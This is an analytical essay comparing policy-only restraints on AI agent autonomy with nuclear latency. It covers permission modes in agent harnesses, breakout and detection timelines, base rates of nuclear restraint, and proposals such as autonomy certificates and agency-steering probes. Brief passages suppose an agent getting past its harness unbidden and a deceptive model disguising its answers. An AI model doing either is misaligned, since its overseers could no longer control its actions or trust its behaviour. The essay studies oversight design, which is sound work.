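# How to judge whether policy alone can keep capable AI systems from acting autonomously

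## What a policy-only restraint is and why nuclear latency is a useful comparison

A policy-only restraint is a rule against using a capability that its holder already has, with no physical or technical barrier behind the rule. An everyday example comes from AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task by taking actions on a computer. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit files, run commands and reach the internet. In its Manual mode, it asks the user before most such actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can leave Manual mode by pressing Shift+Tab. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place, and as of November 2026 this is the usual starting mode for people who run the agent in a terminal. Switching modes changes only the need for a person's approval and leaves the agent's skill the same.

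Autonomy and capability are separate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a deliberate choice. The paper holds the model, its tools and its surroundings fixed and varies only the user's role across five levels. A very capable agent has low autonomy on this scale if it must consult its user before each action. The harness imposes that requirement. It is the software around a model that runs it in a loop, gives it tools and determines when it must consult a human.

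### Rules, barriers and incapacity

A policy-only restraint is a rule that keeps an agent from acting alone when it has the ability to do so and no barrier stops it. An agent may also fail to act alone for other reasons. It may be unable to finish the task, a limit that lasts until someone builds a better model. Or it may be able to do the work but face a barrier, such as an operating system that blocks its access to a folder or the lack of a cryptographic key.

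Real products mix these. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes two layers of control in Codex, the company's programming agent. The sandbox sets what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. In the cloud version, the system deletes stored passwords and keys before the agent starts work, so the agent cannot misuse them. The approval prompts are a weaker restraint. At launch, a user can choose one option that turns them off but keeps the sandbox, or another that removes both.

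The same control can be a barrier to one party and only a rule to another. Anthropic notes that the harness, not the model, enforces Claude Code's permission rules, so written instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. For the agent, these rules are close to a real barrier, but the user can lift them. In a company, an administrator can disable auto mode for all staff, and the power to lift that restriction then belongs to the employer. Whether a restraint is policy-only depends on which party it is meant to restrain, and the party that matters most is the one able to lift it.

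The party that sets a policy-only restraint may be a developer, a government, or a group of states bound by an agreement. A developer sets one when it ships an agent that asks before acting, or announces that it will not let its models do certain kinds of work unattended. Its managers can change the rule, and the outsiders with reason to watch are customers, competitors and regulators. A government sets one when it orders its own armed forces or agencies to keep a human in charge of decisions that their systems could already make alone. A minister can withdraw the order, perhaps without telling anyone abroad.

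When states restrain themselves by agreement, no single state can repeal the rule for everyone, but any of them can stop obeying it, and each has to wonder whether the others already have. The main nuclear example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states that joined without nuclear weapons promise not to manufacture any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check these states' civil nuclear material and plants. These checks, called safeguards, can expose a breach but cannot physically stop one.

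### How a bomb is made

Many states that have made this promise could break it. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann divides building a bomb into three steps: obtaining fissile material, turning it into a weapon, and fitting the weapon to a delivery system.

Fissile material here means uranium or plutonium in a form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium cannot, because less than one per cent of it is uranium-235, the variety that splits readily. An enrichment plant raises that share, now usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, to a few per cent for most power reactors and typically to around 90 per cent or more for a weapon. Plutonium forms inside the fuel of a working reactor, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the used fuel.

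Weaponisation covers everything needed to make the material explode on command. Carlson (2015), in *“Peaceful” Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, lists design and computer modelling, explosive charges shaped to crush the core, specialised electrical parts, and devices that release a burst of neutrons. Delivery usually means a ballistic missile, since an enemy can shoot down aircraft more easily.

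Fuhrmann judges the first step, getting the material, to be by far the most difficult. By his count, seven of the eighteen countries that have pursued centrifuge enrichment developed it successfully, taking an average of ten years to reach a first demonstration plant. A state that already has enough material can make at least a crude bomb with relative ease. Carlson finds no inherent technical barrier to using any established enrichment technology to make weapons-grade uranium, and he puts uranium enriched to 5 per cent, a level suited to reactor fuel, at around 70 per cent of the way there. A country with a civil energy programme can therefore do most of the hardest work openly and under inspection.

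### Latency, hedging and breakout

Latency is the ability to do the restrained thing quickly without having done it. A state with nuclear latency can make bomb material but has no bomb. Some specialists prefer a wider definition. *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (Pilat, 2014), a report on a workshop in Washington, counts many or all of the technologies, materials, skills and resources that a weapon requires, short of full weaponisation, and records that participants disagreed over whether a precise definition was even desirable. The narrower definition is more practical in one respect, because outsiders can look for enrichment and reprocessing plants more easily than they can measure expertise. Sagan, in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, frames latency in terms of how fast a given government could build a weapon if it chose to.

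Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are current examples of nuclear latency. All three can make fissile material, and few if any foreign observers think they are running a bomb programme (Fuhrmann 2026, *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*). Latency is far more common than building weapons (Fuhrmann and Tkach 2015, *Almost nuclear*). A latent state still has work to do before it has a bomb. Carlson calls it simplistic to describe Japan as a screwdriver's turn away from one, as commentators often do, because weaponisation and delivery would still lie ahead.

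Latency doesn't reveal a state's intentions, since a country may have built its centrifuges purely to make reactor fuel. Hedging means deliberately keeping or building latency so that the option of a weapon stays open. Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, defines it as latency plus intent. Carlson draws the boundary somewhat differently and expects a hedging state to have also begun some work on weaponisation and missiles, which would put it within a few years of a weapon at most. Intent is the better dividing line for a comparison with AI, where there may be no equivalent of the missile work to observe. But intent is also harder to establish, and Carlson concedes that the only visible sign of hedging may be an enrichment or reprocessing programme with no clear civil purpose.

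Latency and hedging also differ in how clearly the NPT permits them. Participants in Pilat's workshop accepted that the treaty permits both, and one thought it could not have won wide acceptance otherwise. Carlson wants governments to recognise hedging as outside the peaceful uses that the treaty protects. On either view, a state can remain very close to having a bomb for decades and still, at least arguably, comply fully with the treaty.

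Breakout is the decision to cross the line, together with the steps that follow it. It can be open, as when a state leaves the treaty or uses its declared plants to make weapons-grade material. It can also be secret, and Eisenstadt calls making such material at a hidden site "sneak-out."

### What the two cases have in common

A latent state and an AI agent in Manual mode are in a similar position because each has the capability and lacks only a decision to use it. An outsider therefore learns little by asking whether the holder can do the forbidden thing. It is more useful to ask why the holder abstains, what signs would reveal a breach, and how much time would be left to respond. Governments and scholars have worked on these questions for nuclear weapons for more than seventy years, and the main reason to borrow from their work is that AI has no comparable body of experience.

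The comparison is inexact in two ways. A latent state that decides to build a bomb still has to make the material, assemble the device and find a way to deliver it, and outsiders can look for signs of each step. An AI agent is already built, and its user can let it act autonomously by pressing a key. An agent also chooses its own actions, as a centrifuge does not, so it might get past its harness without anyone having lifted the rule. That would be a failure of a barrier, and the nuclear record offers little evidence about such failures. The record is more useful for understanding how the people, companies and governments in charge of the rule behave.

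### When a restraint is stable

A restraint is stable if the restrained party would not want to break it, or if others would detect a breach and respond before that party could benefit.

Crossing is unattractive when the holder would lose by it even if nobody prevented it. For states, Fuhrmann lists the expense of an arsenal, sanctions, damaged relations with countries they depend on, and the fact that a state can use the option of breakout only once. For a developer, the losses might be customers or liability for an accident. These reasons can be strong, but they may not last. Pilat's workshop noted that many states' motives have changed over time, and Carlson warns that even Japan, whose commitment he regards as firm, could change its position.

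The alternative condition can hold even if the holder badly wants to cross, provided that others would find out and act soon enough to take away the gain. A holder who foresees this may not try, and to that extent the two conditions reinforce each other. They still need different evidence, because the first condition depends on a judgment about the holder's interests, while the alternative depends on comparing times, four of which matter.

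*Breakout time* is the time from the decision to cross the threshold until the restrained capability is in use. Nuclear specialists often use the term more narrowly. In Eisenstadt's glossary, it is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one device, not counting the time to turn that material into a weapon. That definition makes sense when one step takes most of the time, but in the AI case there may be nothing left to manufacture, so the whole interval is the more useful measure.

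*Detection time* runs from the start of the breach until others have evidence they will act on. A rumour or an ambiguous satellite picture does not count as detection if no government will act on it. *Response time* is how long those others then need to decide and act effectively. *Time to advantage* runs from the start of the breach until the violator has a lead that others cannot undo.

The timeline below uses invented figures and assumes that the violator begins on the day it decides.

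| Day | Event | Time measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The holder decides to cross and takes the first forbidden step | All but response time start |
| 30 | Others have evidence they will act on | Detection time: 30 days |
| 60 | The forbidden capability is in use | Breakout time: 60 days |
| 80 | The others' response takes effect | Response time: 50 days, counted from day 30 |
| 100 | The violator's lead would have become impossible to undo | Time to advantage: 100 days |

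Here the response takes effect with twenty days to spare, so the breach isn't worthwhile. If the evidence arrived on day 60, the same response would take effect on day 110, which is too late. The response window is the time between the evidence and the point of no return, when the breach becomes decisive. In the later case, the window shrinks from seventy days to forty, but the others need fifty to respond.

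In the table, the violator has its forbidden capability for twenty days before anyone stops it. Whether that is tolerable depends on the capability. The designers of the NPT's safeguards wanted a stricter standard, "timely warning", meaning notice early enough for other states to intervene before a violator can make a weapon. Carlson doubts that inspectors can still guarantee this, because a large enrichment plant could produce material for a bomb faster than governments could agree on what to do, even if they learned of the breach at once. Only a slower breakout or a faster response would help in that situation. An AI agent's permission setting is an extreme case, with a breakout time of about a second. Nobody could respond that quickly, so the second condition can protect such a rule only if the advantage from breaking it takes much longer to build up.

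## Starting from the base rate: how often latent nuclear states have held back

A forecast of whether a restraint will hold should start with how often similar restraints have held. Forecasters call this frequency the base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. In the best-known study of nuclear latency, Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 31 countries developed the capacity to make bomb material between 1939 and 2012. Ten of them built weapons and about two thirds did not. That is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on a rule, but the figure depends heavily on what counts as latency, and it combines states that were holding back with states that were building a bomb as fast as they could.

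### How the researchers counted

Fuhrmann and Tkach treat a state as latent if it has at least one working enrichment or reprocessing plant, however small. They started with the 69 countries that had ever operated a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was very unlikely to attempt enrichment or reprocessing. They then searched trade journals, IAEA records and other open sources for each country. They ruled out 38 countries, each because at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued the technology. The resulting dataset contains 241 plants, each confirmed by at least two independent sources.

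Later counts differ slightly. *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann 2016) lists 253 plants, and *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024), a talk about Fuhrmann's book of the same name, gives about 250 sites in 33 countries. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) counts 32 latent states, ten of which obtained weapons. The smallest plants are one source of doubt, because a laboratory that enriches a little uranium is often hard to tell from one doing ordinary research.

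The definition of latency matters much more than these differences. McKinney (2019), in *Reactive Latency*, a thesis that uses the Fuhrmann and Tkach data, describes how earlier researchers inferred latency from general industrial skill. A 1984 study treated the ability to assemble cars, radios or televisions as a sign that a country had explosives and electronics specialists, and found 34 capable states. An update for 1992 assumed that anyone could buy uranium and found 48. A later version of the same method rated Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

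A stricter definition of latency, which counts only states closer to being able to build a bomb, makes restraint look less common. McKinney's table of latent states separates laboratory plants from pilot plants, which are working forerunners of an industrial facility. Twenty-two states in the table reached pilot scale, including all ten that built weapons. If only those 22 count as latent, 45 per cent of latent states built a bomb, compared with 32 per cent in Fuhrmann and Tkach's headline count.

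### From a share of states to a yearly rate

The share of latent states that held back doesn't reflect how long each one was latent. The United Kingdom counts as latent for only one year before its first test in 1952, while the Netherlands had been latent for forty years when the data ended in 2012, yet the share includes each of them once. Judging whether a restraint will last the next ten years requires a hazard, which is the chance that a state still holding back will acquire nuclear weapons in a given year.

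McKinney's table gives the years in which each state had a working plant but no weapon. Germany had 49 such years and Japan 41. All 32 states together had 643 latent state-years, in which ten states acquired weapons. Dividing ten by 643 gives a rough estimate of the hazard, about 1.6 per cent a year.

| Period | Latent state-years | States that acquired weapons | Chance per year | Implied chance over ten years |
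|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–1969 | 129 | 6 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 1970–2012 | 514 | 4 | 0.8% | 8% |
| Whole period | 643 | 10 | 1.6% | 15% |

The figures in the last column are based on a constant yearly chance. The table is split at 1970 because the NPT came into force that year. The later rate is about a sixth of the earlier one. No state has joined the nuclear powers since North Korea in 2006, so extending the data to the present would lower the later rate a little.

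Four acquisitions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If acquisitions happen at random and independently of one another, four in 514 state-years are compatible with a true rate of about 0.2 to 2 per cent a year, or 2 to 18 per cent over ten years. That range rules out the possibility that latent states typically acquire weapons within a decade, but it is too wide to show whether restraint is very safe or moderately risky.

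The hazard is also unlikely to be constant over time. According to the dates in McKinney's tables, eight of the ten states that built weapons did so within fifteen years of becoming latent. A state that has held back for longer arguably deserves a lower estimate, partly because the governments that most wanted a bomb have already built one. But India took 24 years and North Korea took 31, so long restraint does not guarantee future restraint.

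### Why the rate needs adjusting

States often become latent for military reasons. Of the 31 countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, 22 built plants at least partly for military purposes, and 21 built at least one in secret. Whitlark and Mehta's statistical analysis finds that security concerns such as enduring rivalries drive states towards latency, while energy needs generally do not. By their count, only five latent states never had a weapons programme: Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain. Another seventeen had one at some point but never obtained a bomb. Spain's place among the five is open to argument, since Fuhrmann cites a 1987 report in *El País* that Spanish officials regarded their latent capacity as a powerful deterrent.

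The data include cases like the United States in 1944, whose government was not restraining itself, so the hazard is too high as an estimate for states that have promised to abstain. Since 1970, South Africa, Pakistan, India and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons. South Africa had not yet joined the NPT when it built its weapons, and India and Pakistan have never joined. Only North Korea had made the promise, and it announced its withdrawal in 2003, before its first test. But a government that expects to want a bomb has good reason not to sign, so this pattern does not show how much of the restraint the treaty caused.

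Many of the states that held back also stopped being latent. Of the 22 states in McKinney's table that never acquired weapons, only eight still had a working plant in 2012. Among the other fourteen, some closed their plants for commercial reasons, Libya gave up its programme under pressure, and Iraq lost its plants to war and inspections. The headline figure therefore counts many cases as restraint even though the temptation eventually went away.

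Whitlark and Mehta attribute the rarity of new nuclear powers to the money and political effort that the United States and the Soviet Union put into stopping the spread of weapons and controlling the technology, beginning in the 1960s. The United States has used sanctions, sabotage and the threat or use of force. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* adds that Cold War conditions were unusually favourable to this work, since both superpowers led alliances and had a selfish interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small. A latent ally under American protection also had less need for a bomb of its own. The rate of 0.8 per cent therefore describes states under close watch and heavy pressure, and it would be a poor guide to what they would do if left alone.

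Better statistics would not fully solve this. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* blames weak predictions on political scientists who neglected the technical facts that determine how fast a state can move. McKinney reports that Sagan criticised technical studies for leaving out the politics that speed up or slow down a programme. A forecast for a particular state needs both the technical and the political facts, and three cases show how much individual states can differ from the average.

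### Japan: a declared principle under review

Japan had a working enrichment or reprocessing plant from 1968 to 1970 and has had one since 1975. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists Japan, Argentina, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands among the states without nuclear weapons that enrich uranium today. All five accept IAEA monitoring. Japan has also separated plutonium from spent fuel at its Rokkasho plant.

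Japan's best-known domestic rule on nuclear weapons is the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which it will not possess them, produce them or allow them into the country. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato's cabinet put the principles forward in 1967 and the Diet, Japan's parliament, confirmed them in 1971, according to *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026), an opinion column for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. They are government policy backed by a parliamentary resolution. Japan is also bound by the NPT and by a domestic law that limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, so its restraint does not rest on the principles alone.

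The principle on introduction has been the weakest in practice. Lu writes that an expert panel of Japan's foreign ministry confirmed a secret Cold War agreement allowing American ships with nuclear weapons to call at Japanese ports under certain conditions. Successive governments privately permitted exceptions to a principle they publicly upheld. The exceptions concerned American weapons, and the panel's finding does not suggest that Japan was making its own.

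The same principle is now under review. In October 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that the government still upheld all three non-nuclear principles, but that there was "still room for discussion" about how its security documents would word them, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*. By November the government was leaning towards keeping the principles unchanged and adding an exception that would let nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency. Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026) traces the idea to March 2010, when Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada said that if Japan's security depended on a port call by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government of the day would have to decide and explain itself to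 the public.

Working-level talks between the two ruling parties began on 10 November. Later that month, the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported that ministers might also remove a reference to the principles from the rules on arms exports, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). The Chinese government has its own reasons to present these plans as alarming, but the reports come from Japanese media. Kommersant's *Беспринципная политика* (2026), published in the Russian newspaper on 6 December, says that the revision is still to come before the end of the year and that most Japanese people support the existing bans.

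None of the reported changes would allow Japan to make or own a bomb, so it still counts among latent states as a clear case of restraint, now more than fifty years long. That restraint may be conditional, though. Fuhrmann quotes an unnamed defence ministry official who thought Japan would begin building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit Japanese soil. This is one official's prediction and has never been government policy, but if it is right, Japan's past restraint would be a poor predictor of its response to such an attack.

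### India: a capability shown in 1974 and used in 1998

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it did not intend to build weapons. India did not test another device for 24 years, although it had proved that it could build one.

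India's restraint weakened well before it ended. By the late 1980s India had secretly begun preparing usable weapons. In 1995 American satellites detected preparations for another test, and the Indian government held off under pressure from Washington. In March 1998 a coalition took office led by the Bharatiya Janata Party, which had campaigned on a promise to make India a nuclear power. In May India tested five devices and declared itself a nuclear weapons state, and Pakistan tested its own later that month.

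India's restraint lasted ten, 24 or 34 years from its first working reprocessing plant in 1964, depending on whether it ended with the 1974 test, the building of an arsenal or the 1998 tests. The list of nuclear powers that McKinney uses dates the arsenal to 1988, and Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) also treats a test as neither sufficient nor necessary for possession. The choice of date hardly changes the overall hazard, since India adds one acquisition in each case, but it matters a good deal for judging India's rule at the time. In 1980 an observer could truthfully have said that the rule against building weapons was holding, and also that India, by testing a device, had already done what other states most feared.

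This measure of latency counts working plants, so it can also miss a state that already has the material it needs in storage. McKinney's table lists India as latent from 1964 to 1973 and again from 1977 to 1988. It leaves out 1974, the year India exploded a device, because India's reprocessing plant was not operating then. India had separated the plutonium earlier.

### Iran: the conditions failed one after another

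Iran has been latent since 1974 by the laboratory measure and since 2002 by the stricter one. No inspector or government has publicly shown that it ever built a weapon, so by outcome it counts as another case of restraint. Yet most of the conditions that had made its restraint believable to outsiders disappeared one by one between 2018 and 2026.

Other states had reason to suspect Iran because, as Whitlark and Mehta note, it became public in 2003 that Iran had tried to hide a nuclear weapons programme. After years of sanctions, diplomacy, cyberattacks and military threats, Iran reached an agreement in 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It kept the right to enrich uranium, but in return for relief from sanctions it accepted a 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment, a small stockpile and much closer inspection. The American negotiators wanted timely warning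 of a breach, so they sought limits tight enough that Iran would need at least a year to produce weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal.

Iran's reward for compliance was the first condition to fail. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then began to exceed them in announced steps. In early 2021 it reduced inspectors' access, and that April it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above the level used in power reactors.

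Just before the June 2025 war, the estimated time to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb had fallen below two weeks, compared with the year that the agreement was meant to provide. That estimate did not cover weaponisation, but the governments concerned could hardly expect to negotiate a joint response in so little time.

None of this proves that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Inspectors had measured the enrichment level and stockpile size, and the serious dispute was about Iran's intentions. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that American agencies did not believe Iran was building a weapon, or that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had restarted the programme he suspended in 2003. Israel's government said that Iran was moving towards a bomb. Iranian leaders had also hinted that staying close to one was useful. Fuhrmann quotes former president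 Rafsanjani as saying that once Iran had mastered the production of nuclear fuel, its neighbours would "draw the proper conclusion". That remark suggests hedging and is compatible with never building a weapon.

Monitoring failed next. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States later joined in. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel and the United States acted on Iran's capability and their judgement of its intentions, without public proof that it had gone on to make a weapon.

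The United States and Israel opened a second offensive on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities were again among the places hit. Khamenei's death removed another restraint. He had declared nuclear weapons forbidden under Islam, and Iranian diplomats had cited his ruling for years as proof of the country's intentions. Outside experts disagreed about how far it bound the state and whether he would have kept to it under enough pressure. The ruling depended on his personal authority, and a successor can rule differently, though his death does not itself show that Iran's new leaders want a bomb.

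As of November 2026, Iran still had not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in June 2025. The IAEA told its member states that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was, what condition it was in or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location was still unknown. The agency asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards restoring access. Six days later, at a meeting of the agency's board, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

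The bombing made any new attempt to build a weapon quickly harder to carry out and harder for outsiders to detect. Any breakout estimate is now less certain than those made in early 2025, because it depends on equipment and material that inspectors can no longer check.

A base rate would have given little warning of any of this. In a tally of latent state-years, 2016 and 2024 count equally as years in which Iran held back. Yet in 2016 Iran was about a year from having enough material for a bomb, under an agreement that rewarded it for waiting. By 2024 it was weeks away at most and the reward was gone, so the risk had risen sharply. Anyone relying on a restraint therefore needs to track the conditions that support it as well as whether it has held so far.

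### How far the record transfers to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for guidance on AI. Hatz found them by searching academic databases and the web and by following up references. They cover the early control of a new technology, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or theory and works that made no recommendations for AI. The sample therefore favours authors who thought the comparison was useful, and its size does not show how many experts accept the analogy.

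The objections Hatz collects are substantial. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is largely software, which is hard to monitor, and it changes quickly. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. There is also no agreement about AI's danger comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima.

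Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful without a close match. Nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry and examples of approaches that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. This argument supports borrowing the questions in this procedure, such as how long a breach takes and who would see it, but it is a much weaker defence of borrowing a base rate, which is only informative about cases that resemble the ones it came from.

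The most serious difference is that AI capability does not stay scarce in the way bomb material does. Bomb material is hard to make, which keeps the number of latent states low, and the plants that make it give outsiders something physical to control. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run it without repeating the work of training it. A second nuclear state, by contrast, must largely repeat the work of the first.

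The best reply is to control the hardware. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that this concentration, and the fact that chips are physical objects, make chips easier to regulate than data or algorithms. In a 2023 study of nuclear arms control, Baker concluded that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than problems inspectors have already solved, provided that governments focus on chips and prepare the methods and institutions in advance.

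This reply works best for the training of new models. Its supporters accept that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. The reply is also limited when policy is the only restraint, because the holder already has the model and the machines to run it. Chip controls can reduce the number of holders, but they do little to stop an existing holder from switching off a requirement for human approval.

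Even if each holder is as restrained as a latent state, the chance that at least one crosses rises with the number of holders. At the post-1970 hazard of 0.8 per cent a year, and assuming that holders decide independently, that chance is about 6 per cent a year with eight holders, the number of states with working plants that were still abstaining in 2012. With a hundred holders it is 54 per cent. If one breach is enough to do the damage, the relevant figure is the chance for the whole group.

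An AI holder may also not match the nuclear rate. Fourteen of the 22 states that never built a bomb had lost or closed their plants by 2012, but a company is unlikely to give up a profitable model to remove the temptation to use it more freely. Two superpowers also worked together for decades to keep latent states from building a bomb. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think this cooperation became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from limiting the spread of weapons. They see no similar basis for an AI agreement until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

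A developer that lets an agent act alone can often reverse the decision the next day, so a single breach may do less harm than a new nuclear arsenal. But a decision that is easy to reverse is also easier to make, so breaches are more likely. The figure of 0.8 per cent a year is probably too low an estimate of how often an AI holder will break its own rule.

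## Stating what is restrained and what would count as a breach

Any estimate of how often holders break their rules depends on what counts as a breach. India's nuclear restraint ended in 1974 if its first test counts, but in 1998 if only the later tests do. A rule against AI autonomy is vaguer than a promise not to build a bomb, and nobody can judge it until someone writes down which act, by which system, in which setting, would break it.

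*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that the word "agent" has no widely accepted definition. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own processes and use of tools. A program that chooses its own tools but checks with its user at every step arguably fits Anthropic's description but not OpenAI's, so a developer bound by a rule about "agents" could pick the definition that excludes its product. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) points out that the field also has no standard way to classify or measure autonomy.

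Naming a product also doesn't specify what is restrained, because the same product can operate at different levels of autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and graded them on the five levels of Feng, McDonald and Zhang. A single chat product could range from the lowest level in ordinary conversation to the top three in its "deep research" mode. On several business platforms, people kept close control while they designed an agent, but the finished agent started on a trigger such as a new email and ran with nobody involved.

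Legislators also have to define what would count as a breach. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Such a ban needs a test for when AI's help in building a model amounts to self-improvement. Another bill, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes, would start by having the US standards agency NIST track how far AI is improving itself.

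### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by what the user still has to do. To illustrate the levels, they imagine asking one agent, which can browse the web, run code and write documents, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises a report on request, completes lines of code | Plans and directs all the work |
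| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports | Edits the plan, analyses the data, takes over any task at will |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking which topics to pursue | Gives advice and asks for changes, but cannot take over directly |
| L4 | Approver | Chooses and analyses the data, stopping only for a password or a sign-off | Approves, refuses or supplies what is missing |
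| L5 | Observer | Produces the whole report without asking anything | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency stop |

The model and tools are the same in every row, which is the core of the argument that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. An agent with little capability can also be highly autonomous, such as one that can only do arithmetic but runs all day in the background without supervision. However, the table doesn't show that a designer can always make a capable agent ask more often, whereas letting a weak agent work alone on a hard task only produces failures. Policy-only restraints concern capable agents, which could work at L5 if their holders allowed it.

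Neighbouring levels of the scale can be very close in practice, which matters for anyone writing a rule. Feng and colleagues note that if an L4 agent can earn money after one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of an L5 agent that needs no approval. Their "user" may also be another AI system, so an agent could count as L1, with an operator directing every step, even when no person is involved. A rule meant to keep people in charge therefore has to specify that the user is human.

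### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to record the designer's choice. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. An outside body would issue it, perhaps a government institute, a non-profit evaluator or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. A new tool or environment could change the agent's behaviour, so the developer would have to renew the certificate after either.

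One proposed test for certifying an agent's autonomy level has the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then adds human help step by step until it passes. An agent that passes alone is L5, and one that passes once a user approves its actions is L4. The test is weak for judging policy-only restraints because it gives the same grade to an agent that gets stuck without a person and an agent whose harness makes it stop for approval, although the second is one setting away from L5. If a user can turn off the approval prompts with a keystroke, as in Claude Code, the developer could hardly show that the agent operates at L4 "and no higher". The certificate would have to cover a version without that switch.

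### Measuring agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose placing the limit in the model itself. They divide agency into three traits: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences from task to task, how far it proceeds without asking for guidance, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles.

The method uses the long lists of numbers that a language model computes at each stage of processing a text. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that estimates from these numbers how strongly a trait is present. A second probe gives a direction, *v*, in which the numbers shift as the trait gets stronger. To adjust the trait, software adds *αv*, a multiple of this direction, to the numbers while the model runs. The operator sets a target between −1 and 1 on an "agency slider", and a controller changes *α* until the first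 probe's reading matches the target. An *α* of 1 moves the reading by one standard deviation on a reference set of tasks.

Regulators could then require tests before release, set lower limits for sensitive industries, let insurers price the risk, and impose a ceiling on all developers. Earlier researchers used the technique to read and change a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph have not shown that it works for agency, and they acknowledge that it needs empirical testing.

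### Four places to draw the line

The main advantage of drawing the line in the model is that there are few models to check. Nearly all the agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Probes also read the model's internal state, which may be harder for a deceptive model to disguise than its answers. But the slider is applied while the model runs and isn't stored in the weights, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. A low reading also doesn't show that a person approved anything, because a harness can keep a model with a low reading working in a loop all night.

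Legislators can also restrict what a model is capable of. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The wording covers latent capability as well as use, so it resembles a ban on enrichment plants more than a ban on bombs. Its strength is that a holder who complied would have no such system to turn to a forbidden use. It would not help in judging a rule that lets the holder keep a capable system on condition that people supervise it.

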